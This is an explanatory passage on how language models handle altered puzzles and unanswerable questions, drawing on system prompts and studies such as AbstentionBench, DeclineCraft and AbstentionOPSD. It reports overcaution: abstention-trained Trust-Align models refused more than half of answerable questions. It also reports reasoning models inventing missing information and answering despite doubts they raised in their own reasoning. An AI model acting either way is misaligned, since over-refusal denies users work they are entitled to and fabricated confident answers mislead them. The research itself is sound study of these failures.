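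O'Reilly's *Unpacking Claude's System Prompt* describes the instruction as a hotfix, a quick patch for a common trick question. *Comparing System Prompts Across Claude Versions* (2025) found that none of the 3.7 prompt's patches of this kind remained in Claude 4's. It concluded that Anthropic had almost certainly replaced them with training, since Claude 4 could count the Rs in "strawberry" without the old counting instruction.

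However, counting letters is weak evidence of how models handle altered puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4 and the later Claude Opus 4.6 both still failed many of them. If Anthropic did train Claude to check classic puzzles for changes, the training had not solved the problem.

Anthropic notes that the system prompts for Claude's apps don't apply to its API, the interface developers use to send questions directly to a model. Fascendini and colleagues tested all their models through APIs. Such tests measure Claude without the instructions its app users get, so they can't show whether the puzzle instruction helped or caused overcorrection.

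### Unconfirmed reports about GPT-5

An unofficial collection of system prompts includes one, dated August 23, 2025, that it attributes to OpenAI's GPT-5. OpenAI does not appear to have published the text, so the attribution is unconfirmed. As quoted in *GPT-5 Thinking*, the prompt tells the model to "pay close, skeptical attention to the exact wording of the query" for any riddle or trick question.

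According to the page's own summary, the model should also assume the wording is subtly different from versions it has heard before, and should second-guess everything in a classic riddle. Neither instruction appears in the excerpt the page quotes. A page on *GPT-5.2* in the same collection gives a similar summary for that later model, but that summary is also unconfirmed.

The difference between the quotation and the summary matters because close attention to wording could help a model with altered versions and do no harm on originals, while a model that literally obeyed an instruction to assume a difference would overcorrect on every original. In practice, a model might treat the instruction as a reminder to read carefully. A simple test would be to give the model originals and altered versions, with and without the instruction, and record both its answers and any claims that the text has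 changed.

### Reasoning training and questions with no answer

Research on unanswerable questions gives a better idea of whether reasoning training makes models more or less suspicious. For example, a user might ask how much medicine to give a dog without giving its weight, which the dose depends on. A careful model should notice the omission and *abstain*, either by asking for the missing information or by explaining why it can't give a definite answer.

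*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have false premises, others have no known answer, and many lack necessary details. For three sets of mathematics and science questions, the researchers kept the answerable originals and made unanswerable copies by deleting everything before the final question. Testing for overcorrection requires this kind of pairing.

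Two of the comparisons pair a reasoning model with the ordinary model it was trained from: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B with Llama 3.3, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average on questions where they should have abstained. They often made up the missing information, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing uncertainty in their reasoning. Allowing more reasoning tokens raised accuracy on the answerable problems but generally made abstention worse.

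Both of those models learned to reason by imitating written examples, so they don't show what reinforcement learning does. To measure its effect, Kirichenko and colleagues used Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The last stage, reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, reduced abstention. This fits the idea that practice on solvable problems teaches a model to give an answer to every question.

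The results therefore suggest that reasoning training makes models challenge questions less often, which should make overcorrection less likely and memorized-answer errors more likely. However, o1 did better than GPT-4o on two sets of questions with false premises, although not in general. Questions with missing details, such as the one about a dog's medicine, also differ from altered classics because they have no famous solution for the model to recall.

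Size made almost no difference in Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, but *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that larger models tended to be better at abstaining. That study tested reasoning models, which the Llama models were not, so size may matter more after reasoning training. Differences in the questions could also explain the disagreement.

Kirichenko and colleagues also checked for unnecessary abstention by measuring *precision*, the share of a model's abstentions that were justified, and found that it was generally high. But if most of the questions are unanswerable, even a model that abstains too readily will still have high precision. The grader, a small Llama model, agreed with human labels only 88% of the time, so small differences between models are uncertain.

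### Teaching a model to doubt

*AbstentionOPSD* (2026) uses a payphone question to illustrate that reasoning models may note in their reasoning that information is missing and then answer anyway. In the question, the rate for a 36-minute call drops to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but the initial rate is not given. Since the initial rate is higher, the call must cost more than $7.20, but the exact price can't be worked out.

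Companies may not want a model to ask about every missing detail. Anthropic's April 2026 system prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 says that people usually want a reasonable attempt when minor details are missing, and that Claude should ask first only when it can't answer without the information. The payphone question meets that condition, but a model trained to ask there might also start asking when it could answer.

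*DeclineCraft* (2026) shows how large that side effect can be. It tested models that answer questions using retrieved documents, including two small Qwen models, called Trust-Align, that other developers had trained to abstain. The training made both much better at declining unanswerable questions, but they attempted fewer than half of the answerable ones.

| Model | Correct abstentions before | Correct abstentions after | Answerable questions attempted after |
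|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-Align 3B | 35.7% | 89.3% | 43.6% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 57.0% | 89.7% | 42.7% |

Every other setup attempted at least 78.7% of the answerable questions. The answerable questions that the 3-billion-parameter model refused were only slightly harder than average. The other setups answered 65.7% of them correctly, compared with 68.5% of all answerable questions. The training had mostly lowered the model's threshold for refusing, much as the suspicious instruction did in the invented example.

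The intervention in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* made reasoning models abstain more often on unanswerable questions, while their accuracy on answerable ones mostly changed little. As abstention improved, so did the models' explanations of why a question had no answer. It looks more like the models got better at telling the two kinds of question apart, since a general reluctance to answer would not account for the better explanations.

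*AbstentionOPSD* reports a similar result from training on a single unanswerable question. Its method gives a frozen copy of the model a two-sentence instruction to abstain when appropriate, then trains the model, without that instruction, to match the copy's word probabilities on the model's own attempts at the question. After training, the model was nearly ten times less likely to answer despite its own doubts. The effect carried over to unfamiliar questions without harming deduction or refusals of unsafe requests.

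Tests of the model's internal activity showed that its ability to detect a missing premise had not changed. The training had apparently lowered the threshold for acting on evidence that was already there. According to signal detection theory, this adds few false suspicions if the model can already tell the two kinds of question apart well. If the distance between the two distributions in the invented example were 3 instead of 1.39, raising detection from 40% to 70% would raise false suspicion only from about 0.06% to 0.7%. It is unknown whether current models can distinguish original famous puzzles from altered ones this well, because none of these training experiments tested them on both.
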